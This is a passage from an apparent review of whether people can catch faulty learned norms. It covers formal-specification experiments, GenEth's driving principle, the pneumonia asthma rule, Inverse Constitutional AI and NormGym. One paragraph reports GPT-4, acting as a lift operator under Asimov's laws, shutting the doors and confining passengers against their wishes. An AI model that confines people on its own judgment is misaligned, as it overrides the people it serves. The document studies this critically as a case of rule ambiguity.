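Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they usually misjudged specifications that allowed the blue team to lose (d = −1.12, where 0.8 usually counts as a large effect). Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They also connect the result to older psychological findings that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort. This error is especially serious when people are checking norms, because it leads them to approve rules that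 permit harm.

People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and their scores varied widely. The 13 people most familiar with the field were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. An organisation that asked such an expert to approve a rule set would therefore learn little from the expert's confidence.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text, and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main obstacle. The result also weakens the argument that logical rules are easy to check because they translate readily into ordinary language.

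Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Only three cited any social science in support of their methods, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

Earlier experiments, which Siu and colleagues review, had asked easier questions of people with training. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students on Z, another specification language. The students recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations only 63%. Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL, and most answers were right. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that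 people had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula. In one round, accuracy on those sequences was not significantly above 50%.

### Asking people to produce examples

If people stop at the first good plan, making them look for more might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL* with a similar game. Before calling a specification valid, people in two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied it. Before calling it invalid, they had to draw one losing path that satisfied it. In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification. The third group answered without having to draw paths.

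Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. Average accuracy was 62% for people who only answered, 66% for those who drew paths without feedback and 67% for those who drew them with feedback. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from about 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
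| Specifications judged by each person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Mean accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |

The rise from 45% to 65% is smaller than it looks, because the later experiment had only two possible answers, so guessing was more likely to succeed. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it for about 18% of the specifications in the first experiment and 30% in the second. This model is crude, since people's guesses in the first experiment leaned towards "valid", but it compares the two experiments more fairly than the raw scores do.

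The paths people drew help explain why the exercise failed. In the group without feedback, a third of the paths broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. Where the specification was invalid, though, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to find plans that worked, but took those plans as proof that every plan would work. One participant took the opposite approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't, the participant only had to check whether it could run out of time.

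This time, people were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones, so the bias towards acceptance didn't clearly recur. One possible reason is that "invalid" had become the answer that took less work for two of the groups, since it required one path instead of three.

Researchers who specialize in checking formal rules have the same difficulty. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a program that turns English descriptions averaging 273 words into temporal formulas. Checking each formula against its text proved slow and hard, so the researchers had software generate a sequence of events that broke the formula, then asked three people whether the sequence also broke the English description. If most of them say no, the formula is wrong, but if most say yes, it may still be wrong about some other sequence.

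In this procedure, a program does the searching and people have the easier job of judging one case. Hurley and colleagues similarly recommend software that shows people borderline behaviours they might not have thought of. Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't default to "yes".

### How far the results apply to learned norms

One objection to these experiments is that the participants were new to the task. Siu and colleagues accept this, but point out that even experts in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand. In studies of Z by Vinter and colleagues, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did, and short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Hurley and colleagues also note that active learning often takes a semester or more to show results, whereas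 their participants had one session. People who checked norms every day might well do better, but an ethicist using GenEth for the first time would also be new to its notation.

Unlike the players of an invented game, the ethicist would know the subject. That makes it easier to think of realistic cases, but Vinter and colleagues found that when a specification referred to things in the real world, even trained people reasoned from what they knew about those things instead of from the rule. An ethicist who reads "harm ≥ 1" might likewise think of harm as they understand it, and forget that the number measures how much better one action is than another at preventing harm.

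The specifications were also temporal, so to validate one, a person had to imagine whole sequences of moves. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. A robot that can move in four directions or stay where it is has almost ten million possible ten-step paths. By comparison, GenEth's disjuncts compare two actions at a single moment, and MedEthEx has only 18 possible cases. The scores of 45% and 65% therefore probably underestimate how well people would do with small ethical rule sets. But people may still tend to accept bad rules, since Vinter and colleagues also found this tendency with Z.

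Neither validation experiment shows much about how a specification's length affects people's accuracy. Accuracy didn't fall significantly as specifications grew longer or more deeply nested, though Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend in that direction. They suspect other difficulties hid the effect, because people already made so many mistakes on short specifications. Someone reading a learned rule set like GenEth's may also have to find one bad rule among many good ones, and neither team tested people on that task.

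People checking real norms would also face different incentives. If they missed a fault, they could lose their job or someone could be injured, which might make them more careful than a payment of 67 cents did. On the other hand, half of the specifications in the first experiment were invalid. Someone who reviews rules that are nearly always right has good reason to expect the next one to be right, which might make them more willing to accept it.

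The last objection is that the rules had no moral content. Few people have strong feelings about whether a blue token reaches a flag, but most would be appalled by a car that stayed in its lane and hit a pedestrian. That reaction could make bad norms easier to catch than bad robot plans. But people can react only to a case they have been shown or have thought of, and disjunct 1 doesn't mention pedestrians. The game also had an agreed definition of winning, while people who check norms may disagree about which outcomes are acceptable. Ethicists have compared their own judgments with GenEth's on individual dilemmas, but that comparison didn't involve looking for mistakes in its principles.

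## Do ethicists and other experts catch wrong rules in what a machine has learned?

The people in the capture-the-flag experiments checked rules about an invented game. Ethicists and doctors know the subjects that learned rules deal with, so they might do better, but there is little evidence on this. Five ethicists once answered the same dilemmas as GenEth, and a medical project in the 1990s found a dangerous rule before any hospital used it.

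### The Ethical Turing Test

In Alan Turing's test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Anderson and Anderson adapted this into an Ethical Turing Test. An ethicist picks the preferable action in a dilemma, and GenEth's principle is applied to the same dilemma. The system passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's, though the Andersons set no figure for "significant".

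Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned a separate principle for each domain. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%.

Only part of that figure reflects agreement on new cases, because 17 of the 28 questions came from the cases GenEth had learned from. GenEth's principles always fit their training cases, so those questions tested only whether other ethicists shared the original verdicts. The Andersons report no separate rate for the 11 new questions. Agreement on them could be anywhere from 69%, if all 17 disagreements fell there, to 100%, if none did.

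One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions, or 95 of 112 answers (85%).

All five ethicists agreed with GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Anderson and Anderson call this a consensus, but the four ethicists from outside the project split evenly on six of those 11. The 11 questions drew 17 disagreements in total, with no more than two on each, so six must have had two dissenters, and the project's own ethicist never dissented. By the Andersons' own standard, machines shouldn't decide those six questions. The most disputed domain was refusal of treatment, where the Andersons concede that people are less likely to want a machine to decide.

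Anderson and Anderson describe the principles as verified by this test. The test is reasonable evidence that GenEth's verdicts on these dilemmas were mostly acceptable, but not that anyone would find a fault by reading a principle. The questions asked what to do in a dilemma, and a faulty principle can still give the right answer to every question the fault doesn't affect. To test inspection, researchers would have to give ethicists the principles to read, some with known faults, and count how many faults they found.

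The Andersons expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise the score. It might do so if the experts who disagreed with GenEth had misread the questions, but if they had understood them, rewording could hide a fault they had found. The project could instead have treated each disagreement as a possible new case.

### What the driving questions left out

Eight of the questions were about driving, and six of those were the training cases. One of the two new questions was about a driver slightly over the speed limit, and the other was about a driver, alone in the car, who starts to brake for a bale of hay. No training case involves a conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm, and neither new question mentions leaving the lane. So no ethicist had to choose between staying in lane and protecting a person, which is the choice the first disjunct of the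 driving principle gets wrong.

Anderson and Anderson don't discuss this fault, which is an inference from the bounds they print. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the next lane is clear. Staying in lane scores 1 on lane and −2 on harm, while swerving scores −1 on lane and 2 on harm. Disjunct 1 favours staying in lane and disjunct 3 favours swerving, so the two actions tie, just as swerving tied with hitting the traffic cone.

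The same thing happens whenever the action that keeps the lane better is worse at preventing harm. Disjunct 3 always supports the less harmful action, so the principle never ranks the more harmful one strictly higher. But disjunct 1 always cancels that advantage, so a car guided by the principle would have no ethical reason to swerve.

With three possible actions the result can be worse. The Andersons intend a system to sort its possible actions with the principle and take the best. Suppose a car has these three, with equal scores on the other duties:

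| Action | Lane | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drift partly out of the lane and hit the pedestrian | 0 | −2 |
| Swerve into the next lane | −1 | 1 |
| Brake hard in the lane | 1 | 0 |

Drifting ties with swerving because it keeps the lane better, and swerving ties with braking because it prevents harm better, yet braking is strictly better than drifting. A sorting program that compares only neighbours in this list would find each pair in an acceptable order and leave hitting the pedestrian at the top. The principle violates Anderson and Anderson's assumption that preference is transitive, meaning that if one action is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Adding harm ≥ 0 to disjunct 1 would prevent both this result and the tie in the two-action example.

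Disjunct 2 has a similar gap. It requires only collision ≥ 1, and the Andersons explain collisions as damage to vehicles. Avoiding damage to a vehicle therefore counts as preferable even if it means hitting someone.

The ethicist who supplied the training cases came close to exposing the problem. In Case 1 the driver is right to leave the lane, but the case is scored as if the automated control would have left it too, so GenEth has no example from which to learn that leaving the lane is sometimes right.

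### How a summary can hide a missing condition

Anderson and Anderson's plain-language summary of the principle includes the statement that "staying in one's lane is important", which nobody would object to. People call a duty important when it usually matters but can give way to something more serious, so a reader who knows how to drive will assume that a driver may leave the lane to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and won't notice that the principle lacks this exception.

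The summary would be just as accurate if disjunct 1 did contain the condition harm ≥ 0, so readers can't tell from it whether the condition is there. One clue, which a very careful reader might notice, is that the summary allows speeding when the driver may be trying to save a life but attaches no such exception to staying in lane.

The formal version has a related weakness. GenEth stores a bound for every duty, and after Case 4 it stored this disjunct as (−4, 1, −2, −4, −4). The final −4 means that the action may do as badly as the scale allows at preventing harm. The printed disjunct shows only "staying in lane ≥ 1", which is easier to read but omits the final −4, the number an inspector most needs to see.

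Written in full, disjunct 1 makes an action preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better, however much worse it is at preventing collisions, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and protecting people. Few ethicists would approve this version, although it means the same as the short one. GenEth shows each disjunct in its own tab, which may also make the omission harder to spot. Disjuncts 4 and 5 both have a bound on harm, and a reader who saw all five together might ask why disjunct 1 has none.

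### The asthma rule

The best-known example of people catching a bad learned rule comes from medicine. The rule only predicted deaths, but a hospital could have turned it into a norm by sending home the patients it classed as low-risk.

In the mid-1990s a project on the cost of health care tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of the others. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to admit, they would have denied asthma patients the treatment that lowered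 their risk.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes how people noticed the asthma rule. The program produced it one night, and the researchers thought it odd, which took no medical training. They needed doctors to explain what was wrong with it, and asked them at the next project meeting. The doctors said that the pattern was probably real, because hospitals treat asthmatics as high-risk and because asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

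Testing did not reveal the problem. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained the rule learner on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. At one setting it classed 1,521 of the test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. But all these patients had been in hospital, so the test could not show what would happen to an asthmatic at home, just as the driving questions could not show what GenEth's principle implies about pedestrians.

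Ambrosino and colleagues warn that their method assumes that patients who seldom die in hospital would also do well at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) state the same assumption in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. The asthma rule identified a group for whom the assumption fails, which the general warning didn't do.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read. The researchers reasoned that it must have learned the same pattern about asthma. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they couldn't find out what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive more aggressive care. The project decided against using the network on patients and chose a simpler model.

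### What the pneumonia project missed

The story is now a standard argument for readable models, but it rests on a participant's recollection two decades later. Neither of the two papers from the 1990s includes the rule. The story also describes a single success, and there is no record of how many rules people read or how many bad ones they missed. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules, with up to 1,040 conditions.

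Even someone who found the asthma rule in such a set couldn't tell from the rule alone how the program would classify a particular patient. When rules disagreed, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and followed the larger total. It classified patients whom no rule covered as high-risk. The asthma rule could put a patient in the low-risk group if no other rule applied, but a rule about dangerously low blood pressure might outweigh it.

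A later analysis suggests that the project missed similar patterns. Caruana and colleagues applied a generalised additive model to 14,199 of the same patients. This kind of model adds up a separate risk score for each feature, plus scores for some pairs of features, and shows each score as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that those patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care.

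Caruana's explanation is that the rule learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so there was nothing to notice. That may be right, but the 1997 rule sets used up to 44 of the 46 features, and a set that leaves out only two must include at least one of chest pain, chronic lung disease and heart disease. Perhaps a rule did contain part of the pattern, mixed with other conditions, and nobody recognised it.

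A rule set can also lack any rule about a whole group of patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, learned 35 rules from another group of patients, some of whom had stayed at home. The rules used 22 of the 196 available variables, and none of the 22 is named for asthma, so a doctor checking how the rules handle asthmatics would have no asthma rule to question.

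The additive model helps here because it can show a graph for every feature, including those a rule learner might leave out. Unlike the original team, the researchers also knew about asthma from the start, so they could look for other illnesses that seemed to protect people. They still couldn't fully explain some odd results, such as the jumps in predicted risk at about age 67 and again at 86. They suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might reflect how doctors treat the very old or be an artefact of the model.

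### False statements and missing conditions

Reading the asthma rule is enough to raise doubts, because it contradicts something most people already believe. The first driving disjunct agrees with common belief, so to find its fault a reader has to think of a duty it doesn't mention, and then of a situation in which that duty matters more than staying in lane. People in the capture-the-flag experiments did this kind of search badly.

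But the asthma rule is also missing a condition. It would be fine if it said that asthma lowers the risk of death for patients who receive intensive care. The two faults are similar in kind, but the asthma rule sounds false without its condition, while the driving disjunct still sounds like good advice. If these two examples are typical, people will tend to notice a missing condition when the remaining claim is surprising and overlook it when the claim is a platitude. Nobody seems to have tested this on learned norms.

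The two omissions also need different remedies. GenEth could already represent harm and lacked only a case showing that it mattered. Software could list the duties that each of the five disjuncts leaves without a bound and ask the ethicist whether each one could ever change the verdict. For the driving principle, that would take 16 questions, including one about harm in disjunct 1. No such list would have helped with asthma, because the 46 features described patients on arrival and didn't include their later treatment. Only someone who knew how hospitals worked could supply the missing condition.

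An inspector also has to know how the rules will be used. Caruana points out that an insurance company could properly use the asthma pattern to forecast deaths and set its prices, as long as asthmatics kept receiving the same care. The pattern is dangerous only when doctors use it to decide who gets that care. An inspector might therefore correctly approve the rule for predicting deaths but should reject it for deciding admissions.

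No study published since 2024 appears to have given ethicists, clinicians or lawyers a learned rule set and measured how many of its wrong rules they found. In the closest study, ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's safety rules, but they saw the correct label beside each explanation. Reviewers of hand-written norms have also missed conflicts that software then found, even though they knew what each rule was meant to achieve.

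## Are rules induced in plain language easier to check?

People have to learn the notation of formal rules before they can check them. Language models remove that step because they can read judged examples and write the rules they find in English. Translating formulas into English didn't make people more accurate in the capture-the-flag experiments, but those translations kept the structure of the logic. A language model can write a rule like "select the more polite output". People need no training to agree or disagree with that rule, but it is harder to know what a system will do with it.

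### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of English principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses during training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process. It starts from pairs of chatbot responses and people's choices between them, and looks for a short list of sentences that lets a language model reproduce the choices. The paper calls each sentence a principle, whereas in GenEth a principle is the whole learned rule. Most of the choices concern the general quality of answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about ethical norms.

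The aim is to find the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p, p_M(c)), with at most n sentences in c

where p stands for the people's choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Because M is part of the formula, the best list for one model need not be the best for another.

The method has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair and the person's choice, and proposes rules of up to ten words that might explain it.
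2. The program turns each rule into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups rules with similar numbers into clusters.
3. It keeps one rule from each cluster, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair, and answers that the rule favours the first response, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. The program discards rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

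The last two steps matter because a language model can suggest a plausible reason for almost any choice. In a test with invented preferences, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry, the constitutions reproduced 87% of the choices. When the researchers skipped the testing and picked rules at random from the clusters, the constitutions reproduced 52%, about the same as guessing.

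For a more realistic test, the researchers used AlpacaEval, a set of responses that four people had compared, with 65 pairs to learn from and 65 to test on. The most accurate constitution favoured responses that include redundant information, give detail and context, show problem-solving, name categories consistently and offer practical examples. With constitutions like this one, the model GPT-4o agreed with the human majority on 68% of the test pairs. Without a constitution, it chose the response it judged better and agreed on 73%. After the researchers reversed all the verdicts, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed verdicts on 66% of pairs with a constitution and 27% without one.

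The reversed test is good evidence that a few sentences can convey preferences the model doesn't share. The ordinary test provides much less evidence about the sentences, because the model did slightly better without them.

### A readable rule with an unclear effect

A rule that favours redundant information sounds wrong, as the asthma rule did, so a reader will probably notice it, but they can't tell from the rule alone what is wrong with it. The annotators might have liked padding. But Findeis and colleagues used two prompts to generate rules, and in one they told the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses and asked it to name a bad trait, so the unflattering wording may come from the prompt.

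A larger test gave the rule little support. The researchers had a smaller model apply an almost identical rule to all 648 AlpacaEval pairs. The rule applied to 7% of them (about 47) and matched the human choice in 45% of those. A rule favouring overly long responses did somewhat better on two larger datasets, where it applied to nearly every pair and matched 57% and 58% of the choices. A reader who suspected that the annotators mildly preferred longer responses would therefore have been right, but the sentence about redundancy was weak evidence for it.

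Findeis and colleagues also warn that a rule can fit people's choices without being the reason for them, and that quite different lists may fit equally well. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models produced different rules from the same set of conversations. One model's rules were about understanding the user's concern and staying in character, and the other's were about inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. The two lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the human choices, respectively. Someone who read only one list could easily mistake it for the explanation of those choices.

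### Why a list doesn't settle a verdict

Suppose a constitution has three rules: prefer the more honest answer, the kinder answer, and the shorter answer. A customer asks a chatbot whether a slimming tea works. Answer A explains at some length that there is no evidence it does, and suggests seeing a doctor. Answer B is one cheerful sentence promising that the customer will love the results. Answer A is more honest, but B is shorter, and most people would probably say it sounds kinder.

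| How the rules combine | Preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Each rule has one vote | B, by 2 to 1 |
| The first rule on the list that applies decides | A |
| Honesty counts three times as much as each other rule | A, by 3 to 2 |
| A language model reads the list and decides | Depends on the model |

People can also dispute the individual votes. Someone might think it unkind to sell false hope. Kindness would then favour A, and A would win the simple vote 2 to 1. All of these readings fit the three sentences. GenEth's format fixes how the conditions combine, so it leaves no such choice.

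Clifford and colleagues measured how much the method of combining rules matters. They used three sets of human preferences and six language models, with 30 rules in each constitution. In one condition, a language model read the whole constitution and chose a response. In another, a program counted the votes of the separate rules and followed the majority. The two methods chose the same response for 73.4% of the test pairs. The language model matched 64.5% of the human choices and the majority vote matched 60.7%.

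Given these averages, both methods matched the human choice on about 49% of pairs and both missed it on 24%. Only one method matched it on the other 27%, so the verdict on those pairs depended on how the rules were combined. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the language model did better because it could decide which rules mattered and fill gaps from its own preferences. If so, part of its accuracy comes from preferences that a reader of the constitution can't see.

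Better rules reduce the problem. Clifford and colleagues tried a version of the method that drops weak candidate rules early and rewrites middling ones, using pairs on which those rules succeeded or failed. One of the resulting rules favours concrete details except when the user has asked for something brief or simple. With these rules, the two methods agreed on 78.4% of pairs, and the majority vote was almost as accurate as the language model (64.6% against 65.5%). But the English rules start to gain exceptions, as formal ones do, and take longer to read.

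Developers could also publish the method for combining the rules along with the list. English is well suited to this. "Follow the majority" is three words, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree for the majority of d rules, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 rules. A tree that applies the same 29 rules in order of priority needs only 59 endpoints.

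### The same sentence in different models

Models can vote differently even when given the same one-sentence rule. When Clifford and colleagues gave the same rules to different models, pairs of models agreed 83% of the time on whether a rule applied. When both applied a rule, they favoured the same response 72% of the time, or 73% with the rewritten rules, where guessing would give 50%. A model that applied the original rules twice agreed with itself 81% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models is each model's own inconsistency, and the rest comes from reading the rules differently. Agreement on the original rules ranged from 65% to 80% across pairs, and the lowest figures all involved the weakest of the six models, so stronger models might agree more often.

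Findeis and colleagues had seen a larger effect with models from 2024. Their constitutions raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed verdicts from 27% to 66%, but raised the agreement of an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, only from 36% to 39%. The older model mostly chose the same responses it would have chosen without them, so a reader who approved or rejected one of those constitutions would have had very little influence on the model's behaviour.

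Hand-written norms have the same weakness. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction, and the second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first. A passenger had told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed not to know this got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

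Asimov's laws are explicitly ranked, so a missing priority can't explain what happened. GPT-4 had to interpret what counted as harm, and its interpretation changed over time. Few people reading the first law would foresee a robot locking passengers in a lift.

As He and colleagues point out, courts face the same ambiguity and limit it through precedent, appeals and accepted methods of interpretation. They tested two similar remedies on language models, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the model which method of interpretation to use. Both made judgments significantly more consistent across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. But an inspector also wants the judgments to be right, and a whole panel of models could agree on a wrong one, such as locking the couple in.

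### NormGym: when the true norm is known

Nobody can count the wrong rules in a constitution learned from preferences, because there is no correct list to compare it with. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by inventing the norms. A language model plays a newcomer in a small simulated café, where the other agents follow a norm that the newcomer hasn't been told. For example, everyone may have to leave by the left door or move only on even-numbered turns. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross for one turn. The newcomer has 200 turns to work out the norm from its own penalties and from what happens to the others. It keeps a statement of the norm in English, which it can revise each turn. Because the norms are arbitrary, the model can't rely on what it learned in training.

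The newcomer then uses its final statement in new episodes. Claude Opus 5 finished its task without breaking the norm in 55% of the café episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the true norm, its figure rose to 91%. This is a point in favour of English rules, because the model followed a single, precise sentence quite reliably and mostly had difficulty learning the right one.

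The models' written statements were less precise. There was one hidden norm each time, but Claude Opus 5 often stated four or more rules. Of all its rules, 43% were spurious, meaning they were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it, and 29% only repeated the task instructions. The remaining 28% were correct, partly correct or contradicted the true norm. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, and 34% of them were correct or partly correct, though spurious and contradictory ones were still common. Li and colleagues counted a rule as contradictory if it conflicted with the true norm, for instance by naming the wrong door, but not if it only conflicted with another rule in the same statement.

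GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the language models under test, did this classifying, so the comparison between the two models deserves some caution. Li and colleagues report a human check only for a different task, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored how close each whole statement came to the true norm. Thirty people saw its scores and reasons, and agreed with about 70% of the 300 scores.

Readability helps most when the reader already knows the norm. In one episode, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a café queue that bends to the left, then invented a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Anyone who worked in the café could cross out the additions at once, but an outside inspector would have no reason to, because the false rules are as clear as the true one.

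An English rule can contradict the examples it was induced from. For more than 50 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a rule that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It had observed other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, and it revised the rule only after it received a penalty itself. An ILP program that requires consistency with the examples could not have returned this rule, because the rule forbids moves that the examples show to be permitted. An English rule comes with no such guarantee, so a reader has to compare it with the examples.

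### Do people's edits improve English rules?

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct what a program had inferred about their preferences. The program learned from 20 choices per person, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw three English statements about what they might care about, such as privacy or tradition, based on that choice, and kept or removed each one. The researchers then compared the program's predictions with and without these corrections.

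Corrections from 146 people made predictions of their choices in the dilemmas 4.5 percentage points more accurate, but corrections from 151 people made no significant difference for films (−0.7 points). In both experiments, people preferred the summary of their preferences that took account of their corrections. People's satisfaction with a corrected summary is therefore poor evidence that the corrections improved the predictions.

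The gain on moral dilemmas is still some of the most direct evidence that ordinary people can improve a learned model by editing English statements. But the task was easier than checking norms, partly because the statements described the participants' own preferences, which they knew better than anyone else. It was also easier because each statement corresponded to a fixed calculation on the program's numerical description of an action, so its effect didn't depend on how a language model interpreted it.

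### What a reader can find in each format

A formal rule has a fixed meaning once someone has settled how to score the cases. A reader who knows the notation can work out the verdict in any case and see which rule produced it, and a program can do the same for every possible case. But the notation makes it hard to recognise a bad norm.

A reader can quickly spot a strange preference in rules written in English, or see that no rule mentions honesty. But the reader can't tell from the wording how much each rule counts, what the system will treat as harm, or whether it will follow the rules at all.

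The driving principle shows how much the second kind of uncertainty matters. A language model that drove a car by the Andersons' summary, "staying in one's lane is important", would probably still swerve to avoid a pedestrian, because it would supply the missing exception. The English rule would then be safer than the formal one, but only because of how the model interpreted it. Someone reading the rule couldn't tell whether a different model would take it literally. Clifford and colleagues conclude that people should evaluate a constitution together with the system that applies it. If they are right, people would need to check an approved English rule set again when the developer replaces the model.

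A developer could also keep both formats, with a sentence for people to read and a formula for the machine to follow. Li and colleagues wrote each of NormGym's 50 norms this way. For example, "Every agent must leave through the left door" is paired with a formula requiring that if an agent's next square is a door, it is the left one. Someone then has to check that the sentence and the formula match, which the NeuroSTAR study found slow and hard even for single formulas. But a program can search the formulas for conflicts and give exact, repeatable results, whereas an automated search of English rules depends on how another language model interprets them.

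## How can a program detect conflicting obligations?

Rules conflict when there is a situation in which nobody could obey all of them, or one on which they give opposite verdicts. People who read formal rules often miss such situations, but a program can search for them. GenEth's driving principle is small enough for a program to try every possible difference tuple. Norms for robots usually contain deadlines, which allow an unlimited number of timelines, so a program has to reason about timelines in general instead of listing them.

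### Why rules that fit their cases can still conflict

GenEth's principle has to fit both a training case and its reversal, so it can't favour both actions in that case. This guarantee covers the 12 difference tuples from the six driving cases and their reversals, but not the other 18,213.

GenEth's search makes conflicts among those tuples likely because it raises the bounds only as far as the known cases require, which leaves each disjunct very broad. Two actions can then satisfy one disjunct when compared in one direction and a different disjunct when compared in the other.

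For example, when the pedestrian steps into the road, staying in lane instead of swerving gives the difference tuple (0, 2, 0, 0, −4), where the values are for collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, in that order. This tuple satisfies disjunct 1 (lane ≥ 1). Swerving instead of staying in lane gives (0, −2, 0, 0, 4), which satisfies disjunct 3 (harm ≥ 1).

### Checking all 18,225 tuples

If P(d) means that the principle is true of the tuple d, a program can look for conflicts by testing whether P(d) and P(−d) both hold. It helps to count the tuples for which P is false. These must have lane, collision and harm at 0 or below, or one of the first three disjuncts would apply. There are two groups:

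- If harm is −2 or lower, disjuncts 4 and 5 fail whatever the other values are. That gives 5 × 3 × 5 × 9 × 3 = 2,025 tuples.
- If harm is −1 or 0, speed must be 0 or below, and at least one of lane, autonomy and speed must be below −1. That gives 5 × 59 × 2 = 590 tuples.

P is therefore false for 2,615 tuples. It is never false for both a tuple and its reverse, so 2 × 2,615 = 5,230 tuples get a clear verdict. For the other 12,995, or 71%, P is true in both directions. Anderson and Anderson did not publish these counts, which are original calculations from the bounds they print.

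| Result | Tuples |
|---|---|
| Only one action is preferable | 5,230 |
| Both are preferable, and each does better on some duty | 12,836 |
| Both are preferable, though one does better on some duty and worse on none | 158 |
| Both are preferable, and they don't differ at all | 1 |

The 71% doesn't predict how often a car would meet a conflict, because many of these tuples would never arise on a road. But the 158 tuples in the third row are hard to defend. Suppose two actions differ only in that one hits a parked car. Disjunct 2 prefers the action that avoids the car. Disjunct 5 has no bound on collision, so it accepts the action that hits the car. The bound is missing because Case 4 is the only training case in which the actions differ on collision, and disjunct 5's bound on harm already excludes the reverse of Case 4.

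### Why calling it a tie doesn't solve the problem

Anderson and Anderson interpret these verdicts as ties rather than contradictions. That may be right when the choice hardly matters, but it is wrong in the case of the parked car and the pedestrian.

The reading also doesn't always produce the ranking the Andersons intend, in which the principle divides actions into groups ordered by preference and every action in a group is equally good. No such grouping fits the earlier choice between drifting into the pedestrian, swerving and braking. Swerving ties with both of the other actions, so all three would have to be in the same group, but braking is strictly better than drifting.

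Only the ties cause this failure. If one action strictly beats a second, and the second strictly beats a third, the first strictly beats the third. A program could therefore discard every action that another strictly beats and still have at least one left. Here it would discard drifting, which hits the pedestrian. But if the car could only stay in lane or swerve, neither action would strictly beat the other, and the program would keep both.

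### Norms with triggers, deadlines and exceptions

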